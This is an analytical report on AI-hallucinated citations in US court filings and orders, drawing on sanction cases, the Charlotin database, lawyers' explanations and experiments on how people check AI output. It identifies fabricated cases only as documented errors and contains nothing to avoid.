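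An opposing lawyer who doesn't report a fabricated citation may still have noticed it and decided that reporting it wasn't worth the client's money. Courts are discouraging this; in Noland, for example, the judges denied fees to opponents who had not alerted them to the fabrications.

### Fake cases in orders drafted by lawyers

In many state courts, a judge announces a ruling and one side's lawyer drafts the formal order. A fake case can then pass from a party's filings into the court's own decision, and each reader may assume that someone else has checked it.

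In a California dispute over a dog named Kyra, the opposing lawyer and the court both missed false citations. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of Kyra after separating from Leslie Munoz. Munoz's lawyer and cousin, Roxanne Chung Bonar, cited two cases in a letter to Torres's lawyer. "Marriage of Twigg" does not exist, and its citation leads to a criminal case. "Marriage of Teegarden" is the name of a real decision on spousal support, but the letter gave the wrong year and citation. Munoz cited Twigg again in a declaration to the court, and Torres's lawyer responded without questioning it. After the court ruled for Munoz, Torres's lawyer put both cases into the proposed order, which the court commissioner approved.

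In the California Court of Appeal's *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026), Torres's side reported the fake cases only in a later motion on appeal. The judges agreed that relying on invented cases was an error, but held that Torres had forfeited the complaint because his own lawyer had written the order. They found that she had submitted it "without verifying the citations", which suggests that she skipped review entirely. It is less clear whether the commissioner checked the citations. The appeals court had no transcript of the hearing, and nothing in its opinion indicates that the commissioner searched for either case.

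Bonar then cited both cases on appeal. She later said she had assumed they "had already been vetted" because they appeared in the superior court's official record. But she had introduced them into the dispute herself, so she was treating the court's repetition of her error as confirmation. In *Citation Laundering*, Mixon uses the title phrase to describe how fake cases gain legitimacy as they pass through real legal documents.

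There is even less evidence of what readers did in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case. The trial judge refused to reopen the divorce in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited both in an earlier filing and had apparently drafted the order. The wife's side pointed them out on appeal. The appeals court threw out the order but made "no findings of fact as to how this impropriety occurred" (Watkins, 2025). Lynch had defended the order with a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were fake or irrelevant, and the court imposed the maximum penalty of $2,500. Nobody has established whether the trial judge looked for the two cases, or whether the wife's lawyers did so before the ruling.

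The same problem has recurred in Georgia. Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, quotes an appeals court that found it "regrettable that the trial court failed to identify any of these errors" in another order drafted by a lawyer. "Failed to identify" could describe a judge who read the cited cases or one who signed without opening them. The Sullivan & Cromwell letter is similarly ambiguous.

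A fabricated citation can end up in a court's ruling even when the opposing lawyer caught it. In *H. C. v. Contreras* (California Court of Appeal, 2026), a mother was seeking a protective order for her son. The father's closing brief cited "Enrique M. v. Angelina V. (2005) 15 Cal.App.5th 788", and the mother's lawyer told the trial judge that the citation did not exist. The judge either did not read the warning or disregarded it, and repeated the citation in a passage copied almost word for word from the father's brief, including a missing space after a section symbol. The appeals court reversed the ruling and assigned the case to a new judge.

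### The orders of Judges Neals and Wingate

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew decisions that their staff had prepared with AI. Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges to explain, and they replied in October in letters to the director of the federal courts' administrative office.

On June 30, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities suit against the drug company CorMedix. Grassley (2025) reports that defense lawyers wrote to Neals on July 22 about misstated outcomes of cited cases and false quotations, some attributed to court decisions and some to their own clients. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Draft opinions in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including cite-checking software whose results his clerks verify, but this one was "an early draft that had not gone through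 the standard review process". He attributed its release to "human error".

By then, lawyers in another suit, against Outlook Therapeutics, had cited the faulty opinion to support their own case, Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* reports. The opinion was a genuine decision by a federal judge, so looking it up and reading it carefully would not have exposed the false quotations. The lawyers would have had to open the cases that Neals cited.

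Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges. His order of July 20 named the wrong parties, quoted invented statutory text, relied on declarations from fictitious people and cited a nonexistent appellate decision, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). Wingate (2025) wrote that a clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft it. He attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight", in which the clerk's early draft went out without the final review. He replaced the order after the defendants asked for corrections. He now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and staff must attach printed copies of all cited cases.

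Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the Fifth Circuit vacated a later injunction in the case on October 22, 2026, and ordered the case transferred to another judge. The panel criticized both Wingate's legal reasoning and the fabrications.

By the judges' own accounts, both orders are examples of skipped review. Neither judge wrote that a clerk had compared the citations with their sources and missed the errors, and neither made clear whether he had read the draft himself before it went out. The letters are dated one day apart and share several nearly identical sentences, including the statement that the draft "should have never been docketed", so they are weaker evidence than two independently written accounts. Blaming a bypassed review also means the judges don't have to defend the review itself, which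 might well have caught these errors but wasn't tested in either incident.

### Whether anyone looked up a fake case and believed in it

No opposing lawyer, clerk or judge in these cases is known to have searched for a nonexistent case and concluded from the search that it was real. Bonar came closest, though she was defending her own citations. When Torres's side told the appeals court that Twigg and Teegarden were invented, she called them "valid, published precedents" and suggested that opposing counsel had searched inadequately. For Twigg she supplied a decision date and two additional reporter citations, all false. At oral argument she could not remember where they came from. She said she had been using online resources, including AI, because she had no paid legal database, and conceded that AI tools might have produced the false details. If they did, any check she made of Twigg was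 at most a check by AI.

Bonar's defense of Teegarden is closer to a failed review. She told the court that the citation was a typographical error for a 1986 decision that "a simple search" would reveal. The 1986 decision exists, but it concerns support for a disabled husband, not pets. If Bonar ran the search and read the result, she looked for a fake case, found a real one with the same name and accepted it. But an AI tool may have found the real case for her, and she may have been defending a position she no longer believed.

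A lookup probably goes wrong most easily when a fabricated case shares its name with a real one. Enrique M. v. Angelina V. is also the name of a real 2004 California decision about changing a custody order. A judge who searched only for the name would have found that decision and might have assumed the citation contained a typo. In the Sixth Circuit case, a hurried reader might have mistaken Whiting's own briefs for evidence that Berg existed.

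Westlaw and Lexis carried the fake Varghese opinion for a few days, so even a reader who looked the case up could have been misled. There is no sign that anyone relied on it. UNC Law Library reports that only one other court has cited Varghese since, while disciplining a lawyer and warning about invented cases.

The lack of examples is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare. An opponent who searches for a fake case and believes it is real has nothing to report, so the mistake comes to light only if somebody else catches the fake and asks the opponent about it. Friscia, Freedman and the lawyer in Nuvola were asked, and their answers indicate that they had not opened the cases. Those answers carry some weight, because having looked and been misled would have been a better excuse than not looking, but there are only three of them.

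### Errors that every reader missed

A false citation that the opponent, the clerk and the judge all miss normally does not appear in sanction records, and even one that is caught may go unrecorded. The Volokh Conspiracy noted in March 2026 that courts miss many fakes, notice others without mentioning them, and sometimes discuss fakes in decisions that never reach Westlaw.

Estimates of how many fabricated citations remain undetected are therefore guesses. Peter Henderson, a co-author of the Princeton study, told Ars Technica in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* that probably a "few hallucinated citations go overlooked", since the adversarial process generally exposes fake cases. That process depends on opponents looking up the cited cases, which the lawyers in Landberg and Nuvola did not do. Liu and colleagues found human citation mistakes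 that had remained in older appellate briefs for years, although opponents or judges may have noticed some of them and dismissed them as typos.

If opponents and judges checked filings independently, comparing their findings would give a better estimate of how many false citations both missed. Court records don't allow this, because a judge who looks up a fake after an opponent reports it is no longer checking independently. To see how the estimate would work with independent checks, suppose that opponents found 40 false citations in a set of filings, judges found 30, and 12 were on both lists. The judges would have found 12 of the opponents' 40, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all false citations, the total would be 100. The two groups found 58 between them, so both would have missed 42. Even that would probably be an underestimate, because subtle misquotations are hard for both groups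 to notice.

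## What sanction records count and what they leave out

In the cases with the fullest records, most lawyers had not checked the false citation against anything. Those cases are a few dozen out of more than two thousand, and a full record usually exists only because a judge demanded an explanation. Larger collections can't show whether skipped review is typical, because none of them systematically records how lawyers checked their citations.

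### What the Charlotin database records

Most published figures come from Charlotin's online list, which covers decisions rather than filings. A case qualifies if a court or tribunal discusses a party's use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that the party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. In Mendez v. City of Topeka, the court had not determined whether the brief contained a hallucination, but Charlotin's own citation checker, PelAIkan, found at least two, and he listed the case.

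Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the database on October 12, 2026, when it held 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, a study of AI models that check legal authority, gives a total of 2,203, with 1,264 from 2026. In Vaquill's count, people representing themselves account for 885 (59%) of the US decisions and lawyers for 587 (39%). The rest involve experts, judges and prosecutors. UNC Law Library reported about the same split in June.

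US entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026. Part of the early rise may come from how Charlotin collected cases. According to Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings*, he started the list only in April 2025, so he had to find older decisions afterwards. Other lawyers now help him with alerts on services such as LexisNexis for phrases like "fabricated cases". They were already doing this in late 2025, when Bloomberg Government put the worldwide total at 712, so better searching probably doesn't explain why the total had tripled by the following October. Liu and colleagues, who found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, also saw the number grow each year. More lawyers may be using AI and more judges may be looking for its mistakes, so the growth doesn't necessarily mean that lawyers have become more careless.

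Each entry gives the case, court, date, type of party, AI tool, kinds of false material, outcome and any monetary penalty. The downloadable version adds the area of law and whether the lawyer faced a professional sanction. No field shows whether anyone checked a citation or, if they did, what they opened or compared.

Some entries have a short note that touches on the subject. According to the note on Mavy, a magistrate judge found that the lawyer had failed to verify the citations. According to the note on Gharavi v. Google, a nonexistent Wisconsin case came from a lawyer's reliance on Bloomberg Law, a professional research service, and the judge refused to impose sanctions. But only seven of the fifty entries dated January 9 to 23, 2026, have a note, and several of those notes concern other matters.

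Courts often don't establish even which tool produced the citation. Of the 587 US entries involving a lawyer, 466 list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

The records give the least detail about people representing themselves, although these litigants are the largest group. Of the 28 self-represented litigants in those fifty January entries, 16 received a warning and five have no recorded outcome. A judge who only warns a litigant has little reason to ask how that person checked the citations. Almost everything known about checking therefore concerns lawyers, who appear in about two-fifths of the US entries.

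### What later studies added

Several researchers and journalists started from the database and read the court records themselves. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases involving lawyers or paralegals, from Mata in June 2023 to early October 2025. She used the orders, and sometimes the dockets, to identify each lawyer's client and firm size. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 90% were solo practices or firms with no more than 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn did not compare this with such firms' share of all court filings, so the figure can't show that small firms check less often than large ones. Only 34 of the cases named an AI tool, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT.

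She did not code how the lawyers had checked their citations. She also left out entries that the database labels as involving experts, which excluded Concord v. Anthropic, the clearest example of a failed review.

Other studies looked mainly at penalties. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026), written for the Maryland State Bar Association, breaks down the 1,240 US entries listed on July 27, 2026 by year, type of party and sanction. Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 entries from 2025 (19%) and 58 of 668 from 2026 (9%), although Langham describes a crackdown. Courts may not have finished with many of the newer cases. A study of fines alone would leave out most of the database, and Langham's figures don't cover whether anyone checked the citations before filing.

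In *After the Hallucination* (2026), Adam Feldman of the newsletter Legalytics (not Steven Feldman, the lawyer in Flycatcher) reviewed 100 of the most recent resolved US matters involving lawyers. He related the penalty to the seriousness of the error and to the lawyer's conduct after learning of it. Serious consequences were much more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, blamed others or repeated the misconduct, and markedly less common when they promptly admitted the problem. The factors he lists do not include whether anyone checked the citations before filing.

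The Ars Technica article *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) reviews 23 cases in which courts sanctioned lawyers. The most common excuse was that the lawyer had not known that anyone had used AI for the filing, though the article gives no count for this or any other excuse. This excuse is also little evidence of whether the lawyer checked the citations, because a lawyer who opens the cited authorities can discover a fabrication without knowing where it came from.

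Two reviews do make a general claim about checking. *GenAI hallucinations are still pervasive in legal filings* (Warren, 2025) discusses 22 US cases found in a Westlaw search covering July 2025 and concludes that none of the lawyers checked their sources. But the search was for nonexistent cases, the error that a check is most likely to expose, and some of the filers were not lawyers. Warren also works for Thomson Reuters, which sells Westlaw and has an interest in lawyers looking up more cases. *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), from the Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession at the University of New South Wales in Australia, covers 520 cases from ten jurisdictions. It names failure to verify as a key driver of fake citations but does not report in how many cases a court established that failure.

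Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) covers fewer cases in more detail. The company reread the orders in 19 US matters and summarized what each court stressed. About half of the summaries mention that a lawyer had not verified or even read the material. None describes a person who compared a false quotation or holding with its source and missed the error. But Vaquill chose the matters itself and included only those in which a court penalized a lawyer.

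### The explanations that 404 Media collected

404 Media came closest to collecting the evidence needed to answer this question. Its reporters started with Charlotin's list and bought the court documents in which lawyers explained themselves, often in reply to orders to show cause. Their article on 18 lawyers reproduces or summarizes 13 explanations, some from more than one lawyer.

The table below sorts the 13 by whether a person compared the false element with its source. The count is this report's own, not 404 Media's. The sample is not random, because the reporters looked for cases with a formal explanation and were particularly interested in elaborate excuses.

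| Pattern | Number | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped review | 7 | Arizona; Florida; Indiana; New York (lawyer whose husband had died); South Carolina; Texas; Washington, D.C. |
| Partial check | 0 | |
| Machine check | 2 | California (Noland); Louisiana |
| Failed review | 0 | |
| Unclear | 3 | Hawaii; Michigan; New York (lawyer who blamed malware) |
| Outside the scheme | 1 | California (AI-written petition about Apple, with no false citation mentioned) |

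Some of these were easy to sort, such as the Florida lawyer's admission that he "did not review the authority cited" in a paralegal's draft. Others are less certain. The Indiana lawyer said he had no time to review a draft carefully, and the Texas lawyer said he "did not thoroughly examine the cases". Both count as skipped reviews because neither man described opening a case, but the Texas lawyer's wording could also mean he looked quickly at some of them.

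The Louisiana entry is the one about Westlaw Precision. Belanger reports that the lawyer eventually agreed that Westlaw had not generated the fabricated citations and that she had only assumed it had. If she also never used Westlaw to verify them, her case belongs with the skipped reviews, and Noland is the only remaining case with a machine check.

The Michigan explanation is the most likely of the 13 to describe a failed review. The lawyers said they used AI for research "along with strict verification" but lost their internet connection shortly before a midnight deadline. They then "missed identifying" incorrect text that AI had put into the parentheticals for five cases. A parenthetical briefly describes a decision after its citation, and an error in one can be hard to see without reading the decision closely. The lawyers may have compared the text with the cases and overlooked the differences,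 or the outage may have stopped them from making the comparison.

Seven of the 13 explanations involve work by a paralegal, clerk or outside lawyer or writer, which fits 404 Media's observation that lawyers most often blame their assistants. In those cases, the table classifies only the lawyer who filed the document. In *Hall v. the Academy Charter School* (2025), one of the New York cases, a clerk used Google to research and draft the filing. The lawyer wrote that she "reviewed the draft Opposition but did not check the citations", but this doesn't establish whether the clerk searched for the cases and misunderstood the results or never looked them up.

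The sample probably just missed partial checks, since lawyers have described them elsewhere. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025) reproduces an explanation from Pennantia v. Rose Cay Maritime, a shipping case in New York. The lead lawyer had used AI to outline a brief and then confirmed on Lexis that the cases were real and relevant. Nobody compared the quotations with the opinions during more than eleven rounds of revision in about a week, and two of the quotations were fictitious. Judge Sidney Stein accepted the firm's apology and took no further action, so a list limited to sanctions would not include the case.

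Skipped review is the most common pattern in lawyers' accounts. It covers seven of the nine explanations in the table that fit the scheme, and the signers in Wadsworth, Johnson and Lexos gave similar accounts. Partial checks appear repeatedly, but clear cases of failed review are rare. However, the way cases enter the records favors skipped reviews, which could dominate the records even if most lawyers checked AI output carefully.

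### Successful checks and undetected errors

A lawyer who can't find a case that AI supplied and deletes the citation has no reason to tell a court. In Brooks, the law clerk found invented quotations, but this became public only because Wilkins then filed a second faulty version. If he had corrected the brief by hand, nobody outside the office would have learned that AI had made the mistakes or that a person had caught them. Vaquill notes that the database is not a complete count and that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

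To estimate how often fabricated citations reach a court, a researcher would have to examine filings that nobody had questioned. The audit that Butler Snow commissioned after Johnson is a rare example. It covered 40 federal dockets, according to EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail*. An audit like this can't count the errors that lawyers removed from their drafts, because it covers only finished filings.

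Once filed, a false citation enters the database only if someone notices it and a court discusses it in a decision that Charlotin or his helpers can find. The Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession lists several reasons this may not happen. A party may correct the mistake early, or court staff may raise and resolve it before a hearing. Some courts publish only selected decisions. In Australia, judges increasingly refer lawyers to the regulator without naming them in the published reasons.

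UNC Law Library counted about 720 federal cases and 340 state cases in Charlotin's data in June 2026, even though state courts handle far more cases than federal courts do, an estimated 66 million a year. Federal documents are easier to search, which probably explains much of the difference. A Hawaii lawyer in 404 Media's collection, whom a court had fined $100, said that other lawyers had been sanctioned in orders that were public but almost impossible to find without knowing what to search for.

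Some kinds of error are also easier to notice than others. Of the 50 entries from January 2026, 47 include at least one fabricated item, usually a nonexistent case. Twenty-four list a false quotation or a misrepresentation, but in 21 of those the same party had also submitted a fabricated item. One plausible reason is that a nonexistent case makes the judge suspicious enough to examine the rest of the brief, whereas the judge has no such reason for suspicion when the only errors are altered quotations.

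This also limits what can be concluded from the Fifth Circuit's remark, a month later, that false statements about real cases had become common. They are common. Demir counts 933 matters, 42% of the total, in which somebody cited a real authority for something it does not support. But in January's entries, these false statements mostly appeared alongside nonexistent cases and had not replaced them.

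The same bias affects the comparison between skipped and failed reviews. A nonexistent case usually reaches a court because nobody looked it up, and it is also the error that an opponent or judge is most likely to discover. A misquotation subtle enough to get past a lawyer who carefully checks it against the source may well get past the opponent too. The records therefore probably overstate how common skipped reviews are relative to failed ones, by an amount that depends on the errors nobody found.

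### Why lawyers admit to skipping a check or claim to have made one

Most of the evidence about checking comes from lawyers trying to reduce a penalty, and admitting carelessness often helps. The Fifth Circuit told the lawyer in Fletcher that it would probably have imposed lesser sanctions if she had been more forthcoming. In many of the cases Belanger reviewed, judges said the easiest way to limit a sanction was to immediately admit using AI, show humility, report the error to the relevant legal bodies and take a course.

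These judges mainly asked for honesty about AI, but lawyers who admit using it usually also admit that they did not verify the output, which is the apology courts expect. A lawyer who had compared a quotation with the court's opinion and missed the difference might write the same thing, because a claim of careful checking invites disbelief. Some admissions of skipped review may therefore conceal a partial or failed check. No case shows this happening, but a lawyer who gave the simpler account would have little reason to correct it later.

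Other lawyers have a motive to exaggerate how much they checked, because Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry. They may say that the office filed the wrong draft, which implies that a correct version existed. The lead lawyer in Coomer v. Lindell, a Colorado case, gave this explanation for a filing with nearly thirty defective citations, and the judge found that the record undercut it. In Prososki v. Regan, a divorce appeal, the Nebraska Supreme Court said that a similar claim "lacks credibility".

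Innocent Chinweze, the New York lawyer in 404 Media's collection who mentioned malware, went further and said that hackers had changed the correct citations in a draft he had prepared. The judge called this an "incredible and unsupported statement", and Chinweze abandoned it after the lunch break. In all three explanations, the lawyer had an accurate document and the false citations came from an accident rather than a skipped review.

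William Panichi, an Illinois lawyer, had reasons both to minimize and to emphasize the work done in a single appeal. According to Belanger, he admitted that AI had generated his briefs, that he had done no independent research and that he had "barely" done any personal work. He also defended an unusually high fee by describing his office's work as exceptional. The court ordered him to give up a payment of $6,925.62 and pay a further $1,000. A researcher who read only his admission would confidently classify the case as skipped review, but one who read only his defense of the fee might conclude that somebody had done substantial research.

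Judges can often impose a sanction without resolving such contradictions, because a lawyer who never opened the case and one who checked only its name have both breached the duty to verify it. Many orders state only that the lawyer "failed to verify" the citations. That phrase accurately describes a skipped review, a machine check or a partial check, and a judge might use it even for a failed review.

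### When a judge can infer that nobody checked

Sometimes a lawyer claims to have checked the citations, and the judge concludes from the errors alone that she didn't. The clearest example is Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty, in which Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein rejected Tricia Lindsay's claim of a manual cross-check because such a check would have exposed the fake citations. He had ordered her to give "a complete and detailed description" of how she had drafted her two briefs. In the sworn reply that The Volokh Conspiracy excerpts, she described only her typical process and did not swear that she had followed it for these briefs.

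Gorenstein understood her to be implying that she had, and called this "obviously false". Lindsay acknowledged that eleven citations were inaccurate. She blamed typing errors, misread secondary sources and the limits of database searches, and later suggested that AI features in Lexis might have produced the fakes. She also said nobody else had played a substantive part in the drafting. Gorenstein found that she had used an AI program and not checked the citations, and fined her $2,500.

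His reasoning works in this case because he defined "fabricated" narrowly, to cover only citations that a quick database search would expose. Another lawyer, arguing that she should not have to pay for her opponents' time, told a judge that typing a citation into Lexis or Westlaw takes 7.6 seconds. The two briefs contained several such fakes, so Lindsay would have had to overlook or explain away several failed searches.

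Even when a cited case does not exist, a judge can infer only that the lawyer did not make a competent check and act on the result. A lawyer who explains away an empty search result, as Schwartz said he did with Varghese, has failed at review, but a judge who reasoned only from the error would record the review as skipped. Such a lapse is easier to believe for one obscure citation than for seven or eleven.

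Altered quotations are much weaker evidence that nobody checked a filing. In Pennantia, the lead lawyer had looked at the cases on Lexis, but the false quotations alone could not have shown this. If the firm had said nothing, a judge might reasonably have assumed that nobody had checked anything.

One-word changes like those in Brooks leave even more room for doubt, because a person could compare the quotation with the original for meaning and still approve it. An entirely invented sentence is closer to an invented case, since a simple search would expose it. The inference that nobody checked is therefore weaker when a real check would be more likely to miss the error, and court records cannot establish how likely that is.

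Concord shows how a judge's choice at this point can change the count. If Magistrate Judge van Keulen had applied Gorenstein's reasoning to the false title, which was as easy to check as a case name, the case would have been recorded as a skipped review.

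## Experiments on whether people check AI and what they notice

Court records contain only the false citations that reached a filing. How many do so depends on two rates. The checking rate is the share of AI-produced citations that people compare with the source, and the detection rate is the share of false ones they notice when they make that comparison. If lawyers remove every error they notice, then:

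share of false citations filed = 1 − (checking rate × detection rate)

Suppose AI tools put 100 false citations into draft briefs. Lawyers who check half of them and recognize 90% of those as false will remove 45 and file 55. Lawyers who check 90% and recognize half of those as false will also remove 45, so a judge sees 55 false citations in either case. In the first group, 50 of the 55 were never checked (skipped review), whereas in the second, 45 were checked but not recognized as false (failed review).

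In an experiment, researchers know where the errors are and can watch what participants do, so they can measure separately how often people skip review and how often they review but miss an error. Most of the experiments below measure only one of these rates or mix the two. In several, participants also had no equivalent of a court decision to consult, whereas a lawyer who doubts a quotation can check it against the decision itself.

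### Whether people check

*Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) surveyed university students and found that 91.6% endorsed verifying AI output. In interviews, some described checks they had done, such as returning to the original source or redoing a calculation. One student had accepted a wrong answer about tax law and concluded that judging such answers requires knowing the field.

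*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 undergraduate law students. Those who had repeatedly encountered fake citations rated their own manual checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. Encountering fake citations may make students more careful, but the cause could also run the other way, because a student who never looks up a case will rarely discover that it is fake.

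People may also describe their own habits inaccurately. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, gave participants advice on whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Those who later said they had always used the advice had agreed with it on only about 50 faces. The researchers concluded that some had misremembered, although a person can consider advice without following it.

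Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University experiment that measured checking more directly. Researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarize academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for related tasks. Students warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning had no significant effect on the mathematics problems, where few students verified the answers. The article doesn't give the number of students or the verification rates, so the size of the effect on summaries is unclear.

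Some participants said they already trusted AI to do mathematics. Others said they verified less because of the time limit, which imitated a real deadline. Another possible reason for the difference is that students could check a summary against the original but had to redo a hard calculation to check it. If so, the result for summaries is the better guide to citations, which can also be looked up. That result covers only how often students checked, and those who verified a summary could still have missed its errors.

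Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, also found that instruction did not help with mathematics. They gave a randomly chosen group of high school seniors a text explaining how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. All the students then solved puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. The students adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the text did not reduce this rate. The figure includes both students who copied the answer and students who worked through the puzzle and made the same mistake, so it does not separate those who skipped checking from those who checked and missed the error.

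A general warning can also change people's opinion of AI without changing how they use what it produces. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. Explaining why AI-generated text can mislead reduced participants' general trust in such text, but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article on their reasoning. A disclaimer that AI can make mistakes had no effect, but correcting the specific misinformation reduced the article's influence. The warning that Reeves disregarded in Johnson v. Dunn was also general.

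*The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined how people used a chatbot to search for information when they could also consult other sources. Some never checked its answers, some asked the same chatbot to confirm them, and some stopped as soon as one outside source agreed. The first two correspond to a skipped review and a machine check. The third may be sound or poor, depending on the source, but one source is enough for a citation if it is the court decision itself.

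*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes another study, which logged the actions of 77 people using a model into which researchers had inserted plausible misinformation. The tasks were a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan. People who relied too heavily on the model often copied whole paragraphs without first understanding the task. Some hesitated over the misinformation and then accepted it. A court would probably never learn of such hesitation unless the lawyer volunteered it.

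### Law students and "verification drift"

Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer, studied real coursework at the University of Wollongong in Australia. Students in his elective on law and emerging technologies had to write a report on the legal and ethical issues of autonomous vehicles and submit a note on how they had used AI. He encouraged them to use AI, taught them how to verify its output and gave them feedback on practical exercises. Of the 72 students enrolled, 28 agreed to let him study their assignments.

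Fully invented sources were rare. Real sources with false content attributed to them were more common, as in Lexos and Noland. Alimardani gives two examples in LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine out of ten cars from urban areas. The source made that claim only for shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport, in a mid-sized European city. Another student, using AI to summarize, wrote that Caterpillar's autonomous trucks had moved more than five billion tons of material in 2021–22. The source gave the tonnage but not the period.

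In LSJ, Alimardani offers what he calls verification drift as "one possible explanation" for such errors. A user starts out cautious, finds the output polished and mostly accurate, and gradually comes to feel that checking is unnecessary. The University of Wollongong's *Why the use of GenAI in higher education is a cautionary tale* says that he attributes part of the problem to this drift.

His data are compatible with drift but do little to establish it. To observe drift, a researcher would need to see the same person check less often over time. The finished assignments can show that an error survived, but not when the student stopped checking. A student who never intended to check, or who ran out of time, could have submitted the same sentence. A student who opened the source on TaxiBots, found "9 out of every 10 cars" and looked no further could also have submitted it, failing at review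 without having become less careful.

The term "drift" also covers two different causes. Alimardani first defines it as growing and misplaced trust, but later applies it to busy lawyers who accept AI output because verifying it is tedious. Such a lawyer may not trust the output at all. Making checking easier would help that lawyer, but might not help one who sees no need to check.

*Borderline disaster* (Alimardani, 2025) is better evidence that errors can survive training. According to its abstract, "a notable portion" of students included fabricated or inaccurate AI-generated information despite instruction and feedback. There was no untrained comparison group, so the training may still have helped. Only 39% of the class took part, and students who had taken shortcuts had a reason to decline. The assignments cited real publications, so participants could consult a decisive source. This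 makes their situation closer to a lawyer's than that of participants in most of the laboratory studies.

### "Cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments run at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School with 1,372 participants in total. They define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but keep thinking about the result.

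Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Shaw and Nave put GPT-4o into the survey and used hidden instructions to make it give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants could consult or ignore it. GPT-4o is an old model, but this matters little because the researchers controlled its answers.

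The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory, 238 of whom had access to the assistant. Those 238 opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed the assistant's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. The table shows the share of questions that participants answered correctly in two of the experiments. The figures for the assistant include questions on which participants did not open the chat.

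| Experiment | Without AI | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The figure of 79.8% overstates the harm the assistant did, because its wrong answer was the mistake people tend to make anyway, and participants without AI got more than half of the questions wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure, and it is still a substantial loss of about 14 percentage points. Access to the assistant also raised participants' average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

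Shaw and Nave classify any wrong answer taken from the assistant as surrender. Across the three experiments, when participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they surrendered on 73.2% of questions, rejected its answer and found the right one on 19.7%, and rejected it but still answered wrongly on 7.1%. Because the classification depends only on the final answer, it can't distinguish copying the assistant, which resembles a skipped review, from thinking about the question and finding the assistant's explanation convincing, which resembles a failed review.

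In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. The time limit lowered accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it barely changed how often people followed the assistant's wrong answers (74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it). Across the three experiments, people under time pressure were less likely to replace a wrong answer with the right one. People in a hurry may therefore suspect an error and still fail to correct it.

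The third experiment had 450 online participants. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. They rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, while the other participants did so 20.0% of the time. Shaw and Nave tested pay and feedback only in combination, so either one could have produced most of the effect, although Scientific American reports that both reduced deference to faulty AI.

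The same participants also did much better on the question they answered without AI. When the assistant was wrong, accuracy fell relative to working alone by about 19 points with pay and feedback and about 12 points without them. The difference is uncertain because each participant answered only one question without AI, but there is no sign that the harm shrank. Pay and feedback seem mainly to have made people think harder about every question, with or without AI.

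Lawyers have far more than 20 cents at stake, but they rarely get immediate feedback. A lawyer who skips checking a citation hears nothing if it is correct, and if it is false, the error may go unnoticed for months. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist and one of Pearson's co-authors, told Scientific American that people who never learn the true answer have no reason to question the tool.

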